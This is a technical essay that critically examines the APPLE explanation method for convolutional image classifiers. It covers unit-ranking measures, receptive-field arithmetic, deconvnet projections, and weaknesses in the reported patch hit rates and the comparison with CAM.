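Training does not set scales at random, so activation size could still be a useful guide. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, tested similar scores to make networks faster by deleting the least important channels.

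Molchanov and colleagues first trained VGG-16 further to recognise 200 species of birds. They then removed each of its 4,224 convolutional channels in turn and measured the change in loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The loss is lower when the network gives the correct label a higher probability. They ranked the channels by the size of this change and compared the ranking with those from several scores that take less computation. The table gives the rank correlations for the three layers that APPLE used in 2018. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

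| Layer | Size of incoming weights | Mean activation | Standard deviation of activations | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Within one layer, the mean activation ranks whole channels in the same order as APPLE's activation sum, and the standard deviation ranks them in the same order as the activation variance. Both are therefore only moderately informative about a channel's effect. The score in the last column multiplies each activation by the rate at which the loss changes with it, so it takes the correct label into account. It did better in all three layers.

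The weight column is a less direct test because Molchanov and colleagues squared the incoming weights, whereas APPLE uses outgoing weights. They also averaged the activation scores over many images, while APPLE ranks units for one photograph. A correlation across a whole layer does not measure how reliable the top five units are.

The results for activations do not hold for every network. On AlexNet with ImageNet photographs, the correlation within layers was 0.09 for mean activation and 0.19 for the standard deviation, compared with 0.57 for incoming weights. Molchanov and colleagues also found channels in VGG-16 that made predictions worse, since removing them slightly reduced the loss. Summing activations cannot separate these channels from helpful ones.

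The experiment supports ranking each layer separately, as APPLE does. For VGG-16, the correlation for mean activation averaged 0.56 within layers but fell to 0.35 in a single ranking of all layers without rescaling.

### Scoring units over noisy copies of the image

*Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling* (Lengerich, Konam and colleagues, 2017) raised a different objection to the four measures, which is that each score comes from a single image, so a little noise might change the ranking. The paper proposed looking for units that remain important across many slightly different versions of the image. It links to its source code, where a reader could check which definition of "neuron" the experiments used.

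The method makes 50 copies of each image and multiplies every pixel value by a random number close to 1, written as 1 + N(0, 0.1). If 0.1 is the standard deviation, a pixel value of 200 usually ends up between 180 and 220. Some textbooks use the second number for the variance, which would make the noise about three times as large. The network processes all 50 copies, and two new measures summarise how each unit behaves.

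#### Activation-output correlation

The first measure is the absolute correlation between a unit's activation and the network's output over the 50 copies. A unit scores close to 1 if the output tends to move with its activation, in either the same or the opposite direction. Lengerich and colleagues intended this to approximate the unit's influence on the output.

Unlike APPLE's original four measures, this one can depend on the class. If the totals of the two channels in the earlier example vary independently and by the same amount across the copies, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.89 with the "bear" score and channel 2 has a correlation of 0.45. For "dog", the two values are swapped. Multiplying a channel's activations by 10 doesn't change the correlation, so this measure also avoids the problem of scale.

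The experiments didn't use this ability to separate classes. Lengerich and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish only "person" from "non-person". If the output is a probability, anything that raises the probability of one class lowers that of the other by the same amount, so the absolute value of the correlation is the same for both.

A unit can also correlate with the output without influencing it. Two units may respond to the same pixels, and both will correlate with the output even if later layers ignore one of them. Some correlations will arise by chance, because there are only 50 copies and many units. If the 256 channels of a layer varied independently of the output and of one another, the top five would still typically have correlations above 0.3. If the layer's 802,816 separate positions did so, their top five would typically have correlations above 0.5.

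The noise limits what the measure can detect. Every copy still shows the same person in the same place, so the correlation reflects small changes in pixel values, not what would happen if the person were absent. Multiplying pixel values by noise also changes bright areas more than dark ones. A typical 10% change shifts a snow pixel with a value of 240 by 24, but a nose pixel with a value of 20 by only 2.

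#### Activation precision

The second measure gives higher scores to units whose activations vary little across the copies. All 50 copies have the same correct label, so a perfect classifier would give the same output for each. Lengerich and colleagues reasoned that a stable unit is more likely to have learned a feature that generalises to other images. They discard units with activations below a threshold, λ, and score the rest by 1 divided by the variance over the copies, averaged over the unit's rows and columns.

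This measure does not use the output, so, like the original four, it does not take the class into account. A unit that responds steadily to snow scores as well as one that responds steadily to a bear.

The score also depends heavily on scale. If two units both vary by 5%, one around an activation of 10 and the other around 1, their variances are 0.25 and 0.0025, so their scores are 4 and 400. The measure therefore favours weak units that only just pass the threshold λ, for which the paper gives no value.

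#### An error in the printed formulas

Lengerich and colleagues give the variance as Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*² − (Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*)², both for APPLE's two variance measures and in activation precision. This formula fails to divide each sum by the number of values, *N*. The correct formula is (1/*N*) Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*² − ((1/*N*) Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*)².

The omission can reverse a ranking. Channel 2 in the example has activations of 0, 0, 3 and 3, with a variance of 2.25. A much weaker channel with activations of 1, 0, 0 and 0 has a variance of 0.19. The printed formula gives −18 for channel 2 and 0 for the weak channel, so it would rank the weak channel first.

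With this error, activation precision would barely reflect a unit's stability, which it is supposed to capture. For example, if two units both average 2 over the 50 copies and have variances of 0.01 and 0.04, the first is clearly more stable. But the printed formula gives −9,799.5 and −9,798 instead of those variances, so the units' scores would be practically equal. The experiments probably used an ordinary variance function, in which case the mistake is only in the text.

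#### Agreement between the two measures

Lengerich and colleagues found that correlation and precision selected increasingly similar sets of units as the classifier became more accurate during training. They suggest that comparing the two sets could reveal features that the network weights wrongly. A stable unit with little relation to the output might be one that the network should use more. This is a reasonable way to look for faults, but two measures can select similar units even when the output depends on others. Lengerich and colleagues did not remove the selected units to test whether the output depended on them.

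### Tracing the score back to the units

Later methods work backwards from the class score towards the image. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) divide the score for a chosen class among the units of each layer in turn. A channel's share is its relevance. They rank channels by relevance rather than by activation because a highly activated channel is not always useful for the prediction.

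In an example with a northern flicker, a type of woodpecker, the most relevant channels included those for dots, a red spot and black eyes. Black eyes are also common in photographs of cats and dogs, so strong activation in that channel would not show which class it supported. Relevance measures the channel's share of the "northern flicker" score.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures* (2026) extends this kind of ranking to sets of channels and tests it on networks including VGG-16. Choosing the most relevant channel one layer at a time often misses the set with the highest joint relevance. Ranking units separately, even based on the class score, can therefore miss channels that matter mainly in combination.

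## How does a ranked unit become a patch of the image?

After ranking its units, APPLE has to match each one to a patch of the image. If a unit is one position in one channel, the simplest patch is its receptive field, whose size and location follow from the network's design. A whole channel has no single patch, because its positions cover the entire image. APPLE would then have to pick one position, most naturally the one with the highest activation.

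### Calculating the receptive field

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for the width of a receptive field that adds one term for each layer:

new width = old width + (filter width − 1) × accumulated stride

The accumulated stride is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions in the layer's input grid. It starts at 1 and doubles at each of VGG-16's pooling layers, which count as filters of width 2.

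A single pixel has a width of 1. Layers 1 and 2 have filters of width 3, so each adds 2, giving 3 and then 5. The first pooling layer adds 1, giving 6, and doubles the accumulated stride to 2. Layers 3 and 4 therefore add 4 each, giving 10 and 14. After the second pooling layer the width is 16 and the accumulated stride is 4, so layers 5, 6 and 7 add 8 each. The same calculation applies to the rest of the network.

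| Convolutional layers | Accumulated stride | Width of receptive field (pixels) | Share of a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 | 3, 5 | Under 0.1% |
| 3–4 | 2 | 10, 14 | 0.2%, 0.4% |
| 5–7 | 4 | 24, 32, 40 | 1.1%, 2.0%, 3.2% |
| 8–10 | 8 | 60, 76, 92 | 7.2%, 11.5%, 16.9% |
| 11–13 | 16 | 132, 164, 196 | 34.7%, 53.6%, 76.6% |

A similar calculation locates the square. With positions and pixels numbered from zero, position *u* in a row of layer 7 depends on pixels 4*u* − 18 to 4*u* + 21. Position 28, near the middle, depends on pixels 94 to 133. Position 0 depends on pixels −18 to 21, and the negative positions lie in the border of zeros that VGG-16 adds to keep its grids from shrinking. A patch in the corner of the photograph therefore has only 22 × 22 real pixels instead of 40 × 40.

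### Why APPLE uses the middle layers

These widths help explain why Konam chose layers 3 to 9 and why Konam and colleagues later narrowed the range to layers 5 to 7. The lower limit is easy to justify because a patch from layer 2 has 25 pixels and one from layer 3 has 100, which is rarely enough to tell an eye from a nose. In 2018, the classifier that labels the patches was trained on crops of 128 × 128 pixels. To match that size, a patch from layer 7 must be enlarged about threefold and one from layer 3 nearly thirteenfold.

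The calculated patch sizes support the upper limit less well. Konam excluded layers 10 and above because their patches "focus on a majority of the image", but a layer 10 patch covers 17% of the image, and only patches from layers 12 and 13 cover more than half. Konam also gives a better reason, which is that a large patch contains several features of the object while the classifier gives it one label. If a bear's head is 90 pixels wide, a layer 10 patch can hold both eyes, both ears and the nose.

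The same problem can arise in layers 8 and 9. Konam noted that patches from these layers still covered large parts of the image, and that layers 5 to 7 seemed to capture the bear with less of its surroundings. Five patches from each of layers 8 and 9 could cover up to 93% of the image, while the 15 patches from layers 5 to 7 can cover at most 32%, even if none overlap.

These shares apply to 224-pixel images. For the classifier that recognised people, Konam resized the training images to 68 × 128 pixels. A layer 9 receptive field is wider than such an image and can cover 59% of it, compared with 12% of a polar bear photograph. The right layers therefore depend on the size of the image and of the object in it, and layers 3 to 9 were much coarser for people than for bears.

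### Most of the square has little influence

A pixel at the centre of a receptive field can affect the unit through more routes than a pixel at the edge. For example, three layers with filters of width 3 give a receptive field of 7 × 7. Along one row, the seven pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the unit. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes and a corner pixel has one. The central 3 × 3 pixels make up 18% of the receptive field but have about half of the routes.

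Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, call the area with noticeable influence the effective receptive field. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve. For *n* layers with equal weights and filters of width *k*, its standard deviation is

√(*n*(*k*² − 1) / 12)

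Going from 3 layers to 12 widens the full square from 7 pixels to 25, but only doubles the width of the bell curve. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) reaches the same square-root rule by treating each layer as a step of diffusion, in which a pixel spreads its intensity evenly over its neighbours.

The formula also gives a rough estimate for VGG-16 if we assume equal weights and treat pooling as averaging. The effective width, measured as two standard deviations on each side of the centre, is about 25 pixels in layer 7, compared with 40 for the full square, and about 106 pixels in layer 13, compared with 196. Trained weights are not equal, so the real figures will differ.

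Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured the size directly, a year before they introduced CAM. For each unit, they chose the images that activated it most strongly from a set of 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each image, each with an 11 × 11 block of random pixels in a different place, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They centred the resulting maps on the unit's position and averaged them. The table gives their results for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

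| Layer | Calculated width (pixels) | Measured width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| First pooling | 19 | 18 |
| Second pooling | 67 | 37 |
| Third convolutional | 99 | 51 |
| Fourth convolutional | 131 | 60 |
| Last pooling | 195 | 70 |

In the last pooling layer, the measured area is about 13% of the calculated one. A second network, trained to recognise scenes, gave almost the same widths.

The outer part of an APPLE patch may therefore have had little effect on the unit. If a layer 7 patch shows snow in the middle and a little fur in one corner, the unit was probably responding to the snow, but the patch still counts as a hit in the patch hit rate. Smaller boxes might also have made later layers usable, since the rough estimate for VGG-16 gives effective widths of about 37 and 45 pixels for layers 8 and 9, close to layer 7's full width of 40.

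The bell curve describes an average. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), for example, adds up measurements from many images to get a clean measurement. In a particular photograph, the pixels that activated a unit may lie off-centre, and the deconvnet is meant to find them.

### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a deconvnet to show which pattern in an image caused an activation. It needs no training of its own, because it reuses the CNN's filters:

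1. Run the image through the CNN. At each max pooling layer, record which cell of each block had the largest activation. These records are the switches.
2. Keep the chosen activation and set all others in its layer to zero.
3. At a pooling layer, unpool: return each value to the cell recorded in its switch, and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero, as ReLU does.
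5. Apply the transposed filters: multiply each value by the weights of the filter that produced it, and add the results to the cells that the filter covered.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 through the earlier layers, unpooling only where the CNN pooled, until the values reach the pixels.

For example, a strip of six pixels might have brightness 1, 1, 4, 1, 1 and 1. A filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 responds to bright spots. Sliding it along the strip gives −3, 6, −3 and 0, and ReLU changes these to 0, 6, 0 and 0. Max pooling over pairs leaves 6 and 0. The switch for the first pair records that the 6 came from the second cell.

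To project the 6 back, the deconvnet unpools it to 0, 6, 0, 0. Rectification leaves these values unchanged. The transposed filter multiplies 6 by −1, 2 and −1, which gives the picture 0, −6, 12, −6, 0, 0. The pooled unit's receptive field is the first four pixels, but the picture peaks at the third, where the bright spot is. If the spot were one pixel further left, the receptive field and the activation would be the same, but the switch would differ and the peak would move to the second pixel.

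The picture can therefore show where in the square the pattern lies, and sometimes what the pattern is. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the image patches that most strongly activated one channel of the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the deconvnet pictures showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus checked the deconvnet's pictures by sliding a grey square over three images. The activity of the strongest channel in the last convolutional layer dropped sharply when the square covered the region the deconvnet had shown. But the strongest channel did not always respond to the region that mattered most for the classification. In a photograph of a car, it responded to text on the car, while the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel.

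It is unclear how much APPLE gains from the deconvnet. APPLE's patches are rectangles cut from the photograph, and neither version explains how to get a rectangle from a deconvnet picture. Konam mentions that patch sizes differ between layers, which suggests that each rectangle is the receptive field. If so, calculating the receptive field would give the same patches without the deconvnet. A rectangle around the strongest part of the deconvnet picture would use the extra information and would usually be smaller than the receptive field.

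### How far the picture depends on the chosen unit

The switches come from the whole image, not from the chosen unit, and they strongly affect the picture. In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) ran an image through AlexNet, kept the switches fixed, and projected back from the most active unit, from another random unit, and from a random mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, particularly for the deepest layers. Pictures from different layers differed in extent, but this reflected the size of the receptive field, not anything the network had learned.

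They also tested whether the pictures could separate objects from backgrounds in 4,276 images. They started from the highest class score and passed the resulting picture to a segmentation program. The table compares the deconvnet with ordinary backpropagation and with a blob that was the same for every image.

| Method | Mean IoU, AlexNet | Mean IoU, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 48.3% | 48.2% |
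| Backpropagation | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Fixed blob | 46.3% | 46.3% |

The deconvnet had a slightly higher IoU than the blob but classified fewer pixels correctly, about 76% compared with 79%. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the deconvnet did not pick out the foreground object. Backpropagation uses the same switches, but at each ReLU it passes a value back only if the unit was active when the network processed the image. The deconvnet passes back only positive values, whether or not the unit was active.

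*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why deconvnet pictures look so much like the photograph. If a network has many filters with random weights, a patch of two pixels in which only the first is bright activates the filters whose first weight is positive. The second weights of these filters are as often negative as positive and average to zero, so the average filter has a bright first pixel and a dark second one. In general, the filters that respond to a patch average out to a copy of the patch.

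A deconvnet records which units responded only indirectly, through its pooling switches. These mark the largest activation in each block, which usually belongs to a unit that responded. Nie and colleagues confirmed this with a photograph of a tabby cat. Projecting back through a three-layer network with random weights gave noise, but adding max pooling made the cat recognisable. An untrained VGG-16 also reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

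Training changes the deconvnet picture, because the convolutional layers of a trained VGG-16 filter out some areas of the image. But the picture hardly depends on the class. When Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat, the picture stayed almost the same.

These experiments projected back from the end of the network, whereas APPLE starts in layers 5 to 7, with only two pooling layers below. The effect is probably weaker there, since Mahendran and Vedaldi found it strongest in the deepest layers. It also doesn't change the location of an APPLE patch, which depends on the unit's position. However, a reader could mistake the picture for a description of what the unit detects. Two channels at the same position have the same receptive field, and both could produce a picture of the bear's nose even if one detects dark spots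 and the other vertical edges.

### Networks with strides and skip connections

Many later CNNs shrink their grids mainly by moving a filter two cells at a time (a stride of 2) instead of by max pooling. The receptive-field formula still works, since a stride of 2 doubles the accumulated stride just as pooling does, but these layers have no switches. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), the deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure from the higher layers of a network without max pooling. Average pooling causes the same difficulty. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), deconvnet pictures kept many of the image's edges with max pooling but had no discernible structure with average pooling.

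*Striving for Simplicity* addressed this problem with guided backpropagation, which combines the deconvnet's treatment of ReLU with that of ordinary backpropagation and gives clear pictures without switches. However, the explanation by Nie and colleagues applies even more directly to this method, because guided backpropagation records exactly which units responded, and this record allows it to recover the image.

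ResNets such as ResNet-50 also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer. Nie and colleagues got similar pictures from ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but the ResNet-50 pictures had grid-like textures, which they suspected came from the skip connections. Strides could also cause these textures. A filter of width 3 that moves two cells at a time covers some cells twice and others once, so projecting back through it can leave a regular pattern.

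Skip connections also make the receptive field a poorer guide to what a unit depends on. When the paths through a network line up, the one with the largest receptive field determines the size of the square. Two 3 × 3 layers with a skip connection around them, for example, still have a 5 × 5 receptive field, but the central cell also contributes directly. Luo and colleagues show that skip connections shrink the effective receptive field. In a ResNet they trained to segment street scenes, the calculated receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective one was about 100 pixels wide before training and 150 afterwards. If APPLE drew its boxes from the calculated receptive field in such a network, more than nine tenths of each box would lie outside the area that noticeably influenced the unit.

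## Do the top-ranked patches land on the object, and cover more of it than CAM?

Three publications by overlapping teams at Carnegie Mellon University checked whether top-ranked patches land on the object. All three used the patch hit rate, the share of patches that contain at least one pixel of the object. For the top five patches per layer, the rates range from 0.91 to 0.96. These rates are less impressive if a patch would often touch the object regardless of its rank.

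### The three experiments

Konam collected 10 polar bear photographs from the internet, with backgrounds such as snow, rocks and water. Each of the four APPLE measures selected 35 patches per photograph, five from each of layers 3 to 9, so each hit rate is calculated from 350 patches.

Lengerich and colleagues used five photographs of people and a VGG-16 trained to tell "person" from "non-person". They took patches from the same seven layers and compared the four APPLE measures with their own two, activation-output correlation and activation precision. They also report hit rates for the top 20 patches, presumably 20 per layer.

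Konam and colleagues used 360 photographs from the internet, 120 each of polar bears, Great Pyrenees (a large white dog breed) and people. They used each measure to select 15 patches per photograph from layers 5 to 7. This is the only one of the three experiments with a control, for which they picked five units at random from each layer.

| Measure | Konam, 10 bears | Lengerich and colleagues, 5 people, top 5 | Same, top 20 | Konam and colleagues, 360 photographs |
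|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight sum | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Weight variance | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Activation sum | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Activation variance | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Activation-output correlation | – | 0.93 | 0.85 | – |
| Activation precision | – | 0.96 | 0.91 | – |
| Random units | – | – | – | 0.54 |

The first two results columns have the same four figures for the APPLE measures, although one experiment used bears and the other used people, with differently trained networks. With 350 patches in one sample and 175 in the other, two measurements of the same underlying rate would typically differ by about 2 percentage points, so four exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The later paper may have reused the thesis's figures, but it doesn't comment on the match. If it did reuse them, the top-five column compares the new measures on people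 with the old ones on bears, and the 0.96 for activation precision has no proper comparison.

The top-20 column doesn't have this problem. Activation precision clearly leads there, at 0.91 against 0.79 to 0.82 for the APPLE measures, and it dropped only 5 points between the top 5 and the top 20. However, all these results come from five photographs.

For judging how far the result would generalise, the thesis sample is also closer to 10 photographs than to 350 patches. Konam reports that 8 of the 40 runs (four measures on 10 photographs) had a perfect hit rate. If every patch had an independent 92% chance of being a hit, only about 2 of the 40 runs would be perfect. The misses must therefore have been concentrated in certain photographs, probably those in which the bear was small or hard to tell from its surroundings.

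### How often would a random patch hit?

Suppose the object is a 112 × 112 pixel square in the middle of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, so it fills a quarter of the image. A layer 5 patch is 24 pixels wide. Its left edge can be in 201 places if the whole patch must fit in the photograph, and in 135 of those the patch overlaps the object's columns. The same holds for the rows, so a random patch touches the object with a probability of (135/201)², or 45%.

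The last column of the next table uses a slightly different rule, which picks a random position in the layer's grid, as a random choice of unit presumably would. Patches at positions near the border extend past the edge of the photograph and rarely reach the object.

| Layer | Patch width (pixels) | Hit rate, random patch inside the photograph | Hit rate, random position in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
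| 5 | 24 | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 32 | 55% | 41% |
| 7 | 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Average | | 56% | 41% |

The random units in the 2018 experiment had a hit rate of 54%, about what this calculation predicts for objects that fill between a quarter and a third of the photograph. That result is therefore believable, and the right baseline for 0.93 is about one half, not zero.

The probability that a random patch hits the object rises quickly with the object's size. A centred square object 180 pixels wide leaves a 22-pixel margin on each side, which is narrower than the smallest patch, so every patch that fits inside the photograph would be a hit.

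Small photographs have the same effect. Lengerich and colleagues don't give the size of their test images, but suppose they were 68 × 128 pixels, like the training images for the thesis's person classifier, with a person 24 pixels wide and 90 tall in the middle. Every patch from layers 8 and 9 would touch the person, and random positions over all seven layers would have a hit rate of about 0.71. The activation sum's 0.79 for the top 20 would then be only modestly better than chance, while activation precision's 0.91 would still be substantially better.

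### What counts as a hit

A layer 7 patch counts as a hit even if only one of its 1,600 pixels falls on the bear. This rule favours large patches. In the example with the 112-pixel object, the chance that a random patch touches the object rises from 45% in layer 5 to 67% in layer 7, but the chance that it lies wholly on the object falls from 20% to 16%. Konam and colleagues describe their 93% as the share of patches "centered around the object", a much stricter condition than the one they measured.

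All three teams also decided what was a hit by comparing the patches with the photographs by eye, which meant 5,400 judgements for each measure in the 2018 experiment. None of the publications mentions a second judge or says that the judges were unaware of which measure had selected a patch. This hardly matters for a patch on a bear's nose. But the white animals in both APPLE publications were chosen partly because they resemble their backgrounds, so people could disagree about whether a small, pale patch contains the edge of a polar bear or only snow. An outline of each animal, drawn before anyone had seen the patches, would have removed most of this doubt.

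*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) had already dealt with some of these problems in a similar test called the pointing game. A method draws a heatmap for a class known to be in the photograph, and scores a hit if the map's highest point lies within 15 pixels of an object of that class, as marked by existing boxes or outlines. The test also has a baseline that always points at the centre, regardless of the network or the photograph.

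The baseline does surprisingly well, with a hit rate of 69.5% on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection for object detection. Zhang and colleagues call the game "trivial for images with large dominant objects", so they also report results for a difficult subset, in which objects of the class cover less than a quarter of the photograph and at least one other kind of object is present. COCO, the second collection in the table, has more crowded scenes. Both heatmap methods ran on GoogLeNet.

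| Method | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the photograph | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| Deconvnet | 74.3% | 49.4% | 35.7% | 27.9% |
| CAM | 80.8% | 61.9% | 41.6% | 35.0% |

On all the VOC photographs, the deconvnet scored less than 5 points higher than pointing at the centre. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, repeated the test with new software and got 67.5% for a deconvnet on VGG-16, slightly below their centre baseline of 69.6%. These deconvnets started from a class score at the end of the network, while APPLE starts from ranked units in the middle, so the results don't measure how well APPLE works. But they show that a method can have a hit rate near 70% while giving almost no information about where the object is.

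The APPLE experiments lack such a baseline. In the example with the 112-pixel object, 15 patches stacked at the centre of every photograph would have a hit rate of 100%. Real photographs vary more, but people who photograph a polar bear tend to put it near the middle. Choosing photographs that contain several kinds of object, as in the difficult subset, would make the test harder and would also check whether the patches follow the class, which the four APPLE measures do not use.

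A method can hit the object more often but cover it less well. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method on GoogLeNet. One subtracts, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves mainly the most distinctive parts. This version was better at pointing, with 85.1% against 79.3% on all VOC photographs. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object, it failed on 57.0% of photographs, compared with 38.7% for the version without subtraction.

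### Why did ranked units do better than random ones?

The difference between 0.93 and 0.54 is too large to be noise, even if the patches from each photograph are far from independent, so ranked units land on the object more often than random ones. But the control doesn't show whether this is because the measures identify units that matter to the classification.

Many units in a layer have zero activation for a given photograph. Ranking by activation sum avoids these units, while a random choice may include them. Drawing at random from only the active units would be a fairer control, because it would separate the benefit of ranking units from the benefit of skipping inactive ones.

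Another possibility is that the measures mainly find contrast. A dark nose on white fur should produce strong activations in the middle layers of almost any CNN, whether or not the later layers use them. In a photograph of one animal in front of snow or grass, many of the sharpest patterns belong to the animal, so a program that picked the 15 highest-contrast patches without using a network might also do well. If its hit rate reached 0.9, the measures' hit rate would be evidence more about the photographs than about VGG-16.

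The hit rates of the weight sum (0.91) and weight variance (0.92) are harder to explain. They are about the same as those of the activation measures, even though the weight measures give every active position in a channel the same score and so shouldn't favour the bear over the snow. Something other than the weights must have determined where those patches landed. For example, the software could have ranked whole channels and then used each channel's most active position, but then randomly chosen channels should have benefited too, unless the control skipped this step.

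Konam and colleagues take the similar results to mean that all four measures are successful and that any of them would do. The similarity could equally mean that the choice of measure made little difference because a shared later step determined where the patches went. Examining the software could show which explanation is right, but the formulas and hit rates alone can't.

### What do the patches contain?

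APPLE also names each patch, using the separate classifier trained on body parts and background. Label precision is the share of patches for which this name matches one that the researchers gave by hand. In the top-2 column, either of the classifier's two most likely names may be the right one. These are the 2018 results:

| Units ranked by | Label precision, top-1 | Label precision, top-2 |
|---|---|---|
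| Weight sum | 0.610 | 0.810 |
| Weight variance | 0.632 | 0.784 |
| Activation sum | 0.697 | 0.832 |
| Activation variance | 0.641 | 0.871 |
| Random units | 0.614 | 0.782 |

The classifier labeled patches from random units correctly about as often as patches from ranked units. Ranking by activation sum was 8 points better than random in the top-1 column, but ranking by weight sum was slightly worse. Konam and colleagues find this unsurprising because "none" is one of the possible labels. A random patch often shows only background, and "none" is then the correct label.

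That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit Konam's thesis, which reports a precision below 0.1 for background patches. In 2018, 46% of the random patches contained no part of the object. If the classifier had named fewer than a tenth of these correctly, the overall precision would have been less than 0.54 + 0.046 = 0.586, even if it had named all the others correctly. The reported figure is 0.614. Either the classifier had become much better at recognising background by 2018, or the two publications counted differently.

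The classifier's weakness with background can mislead readers of an APPLE explanation. With a hit rate of 0.92, about 3 of the 35 patches in a thesis photograph miss the bear. If the classifier recognises fewer than a tenth of these as background, it labels nearly all of them as fur, a paw or some other body part, and readers can't tell from the labels that the network might have been responding to snow.

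Label precision measures how well the second classifier names whatever patch it receives, so it can't support the claim that the ranked units are important. Comparing how often each label occurs among ranked and random units would be more useful. If ranked units landed on eyes and noses far more often, that would at least show that the ranking favors distinctive parts. Neither APPLE publication gives these counts.

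Lengerich and colleagues also tested whether the top patches from each image contain enough information to tell people from non-people. They trained a small CNN on these patches and measured its accuracy on images held back from training.

| Measure | Accuracy, top 5 patches | Accuracy, top 20 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Activation precision | 94.0% | 90.1% |
| Weight variance | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| Activation sum | 73.4% | 86.2% |
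| Activation variance | 71.1% | 85.7% |
| Activation-output correlation | 70.5% | 93.1% |
| Weight sum | 60.7% | 70.3% |

For the top 5, activation precision had both the highest accuracy and the highest hit rate, but otherwise the hit rate is a poor guide to accuracy. The weight sum had the second-highest hit rate for the top 5 (0.94) but the lowest accuracy. For the top 20, weight variance had one of the lowest hit rates (0.80) but the highest accuracy. A patch of plain clothing is a hit but may give little evidence of whether the image contains a person, while a patch of street beside someone's feet could give more.

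This test is also limited because the small CNN learned to use the patches from scratch. Its accuracy reflects what information they contain, but VGG-16 may have used different information.

### The comparison with CAM

Konam and colleagues claim that the patch outlines always enclose more of the object than CAM does. Their evidence is a figure that shows red outlines on three photographs next to CAM heatmaps. They do not report coverage measurements for either method, so the claim rests on three examples that readers have to judge by eye.

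In the thesis, Konam made a weaker claim from the same kind of evidence, finding by inspection that patches from layers 3 to 7 "roughly cover the same areas as CAM". Those layers include the three used in 2018, layers 5 to 7, and give ten more patches per photograph. The thesis figure used weight sum and the 2018 figure used activation sum, which might explain some of the difference. But weight sum had the higher hit rate in the thesis, so there is no obvious reason for it to cover so much less.

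CAM often misses parts of an object. Zhou and colleagues' own maps for a briard (a breed of dog) and a hen highlight mainly the head. A set of patches spread over the animal could well cover more than such a map.

How much of an object CAM marks depends on the cut-off, and a low enough cut-off includes the whole object and most of the background. Neither APPLE publication gives a cut-off for its CAM heatmaps, so "covering more of the object than CAM" has no definite meaning. Where the colours in a heatmap seem to end depends on the colour scale.

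Konam considered measuring overlap but objected that the patches contain background as well as bear, which would "bias our results lower than reality". An overlap measure such as IoU is lower for a region with a lot of background because that region locates the object less accurately. Leaving the background out of the score removes the main penalty for drawing larger boxes.

#### How much can 15 patches cover?

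If each unit is one position, the 15 patches from layers 5 to 7 cover at most 16,000 pixels, or 32% of the photograph. If a bear fills half the photograph, they can cover at most 64% of the bear, and only if no two patches overlap and none includes background.

Real patches overlap a great deal. For example, the top five units in each layer might be neighbours in one row of the grid, all responding to the bear's nose. Neighbouring patches in these layers are offset by only 4 pixels, so the five layer 7 patches would together cover 40 × 56 pixels. If the smaller patches from layers 5 and 6 lay within the same area, all 15 would cover 2,240 pixels, or 4.5% of the photograph.

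The patches alone therefore can't cover all of a large object. The claim can hold only for what Konam and colleagues call the patches' "entire outline", if this means a line around all the patches that includes the space between them. They don't define the term further. The simplest such outline is the smallest rectangle that contains every patch.

#### How an outline gains coverage

If one layer 5 patch lies just inside the top left corner of the centred 112-pixel object and another lies just inside the bottom right, the two patches cover only 9% of the object. But the smallest rectangle around them includes everything in between, so it matches the object exactly and has an IoU of 1.

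Adding a layer 7 patch in the top left corner of the photograph, where there is only snow, enlarges the rectangle to 168 × 168 pixels. The rectangle still covers 100% of the object, but more than half of its area is now background, and its IoU falls to 0.44. It now fails the usual criterion of 0.5, although a comparison based only on how much of the object is inside the rectangle would show no change.

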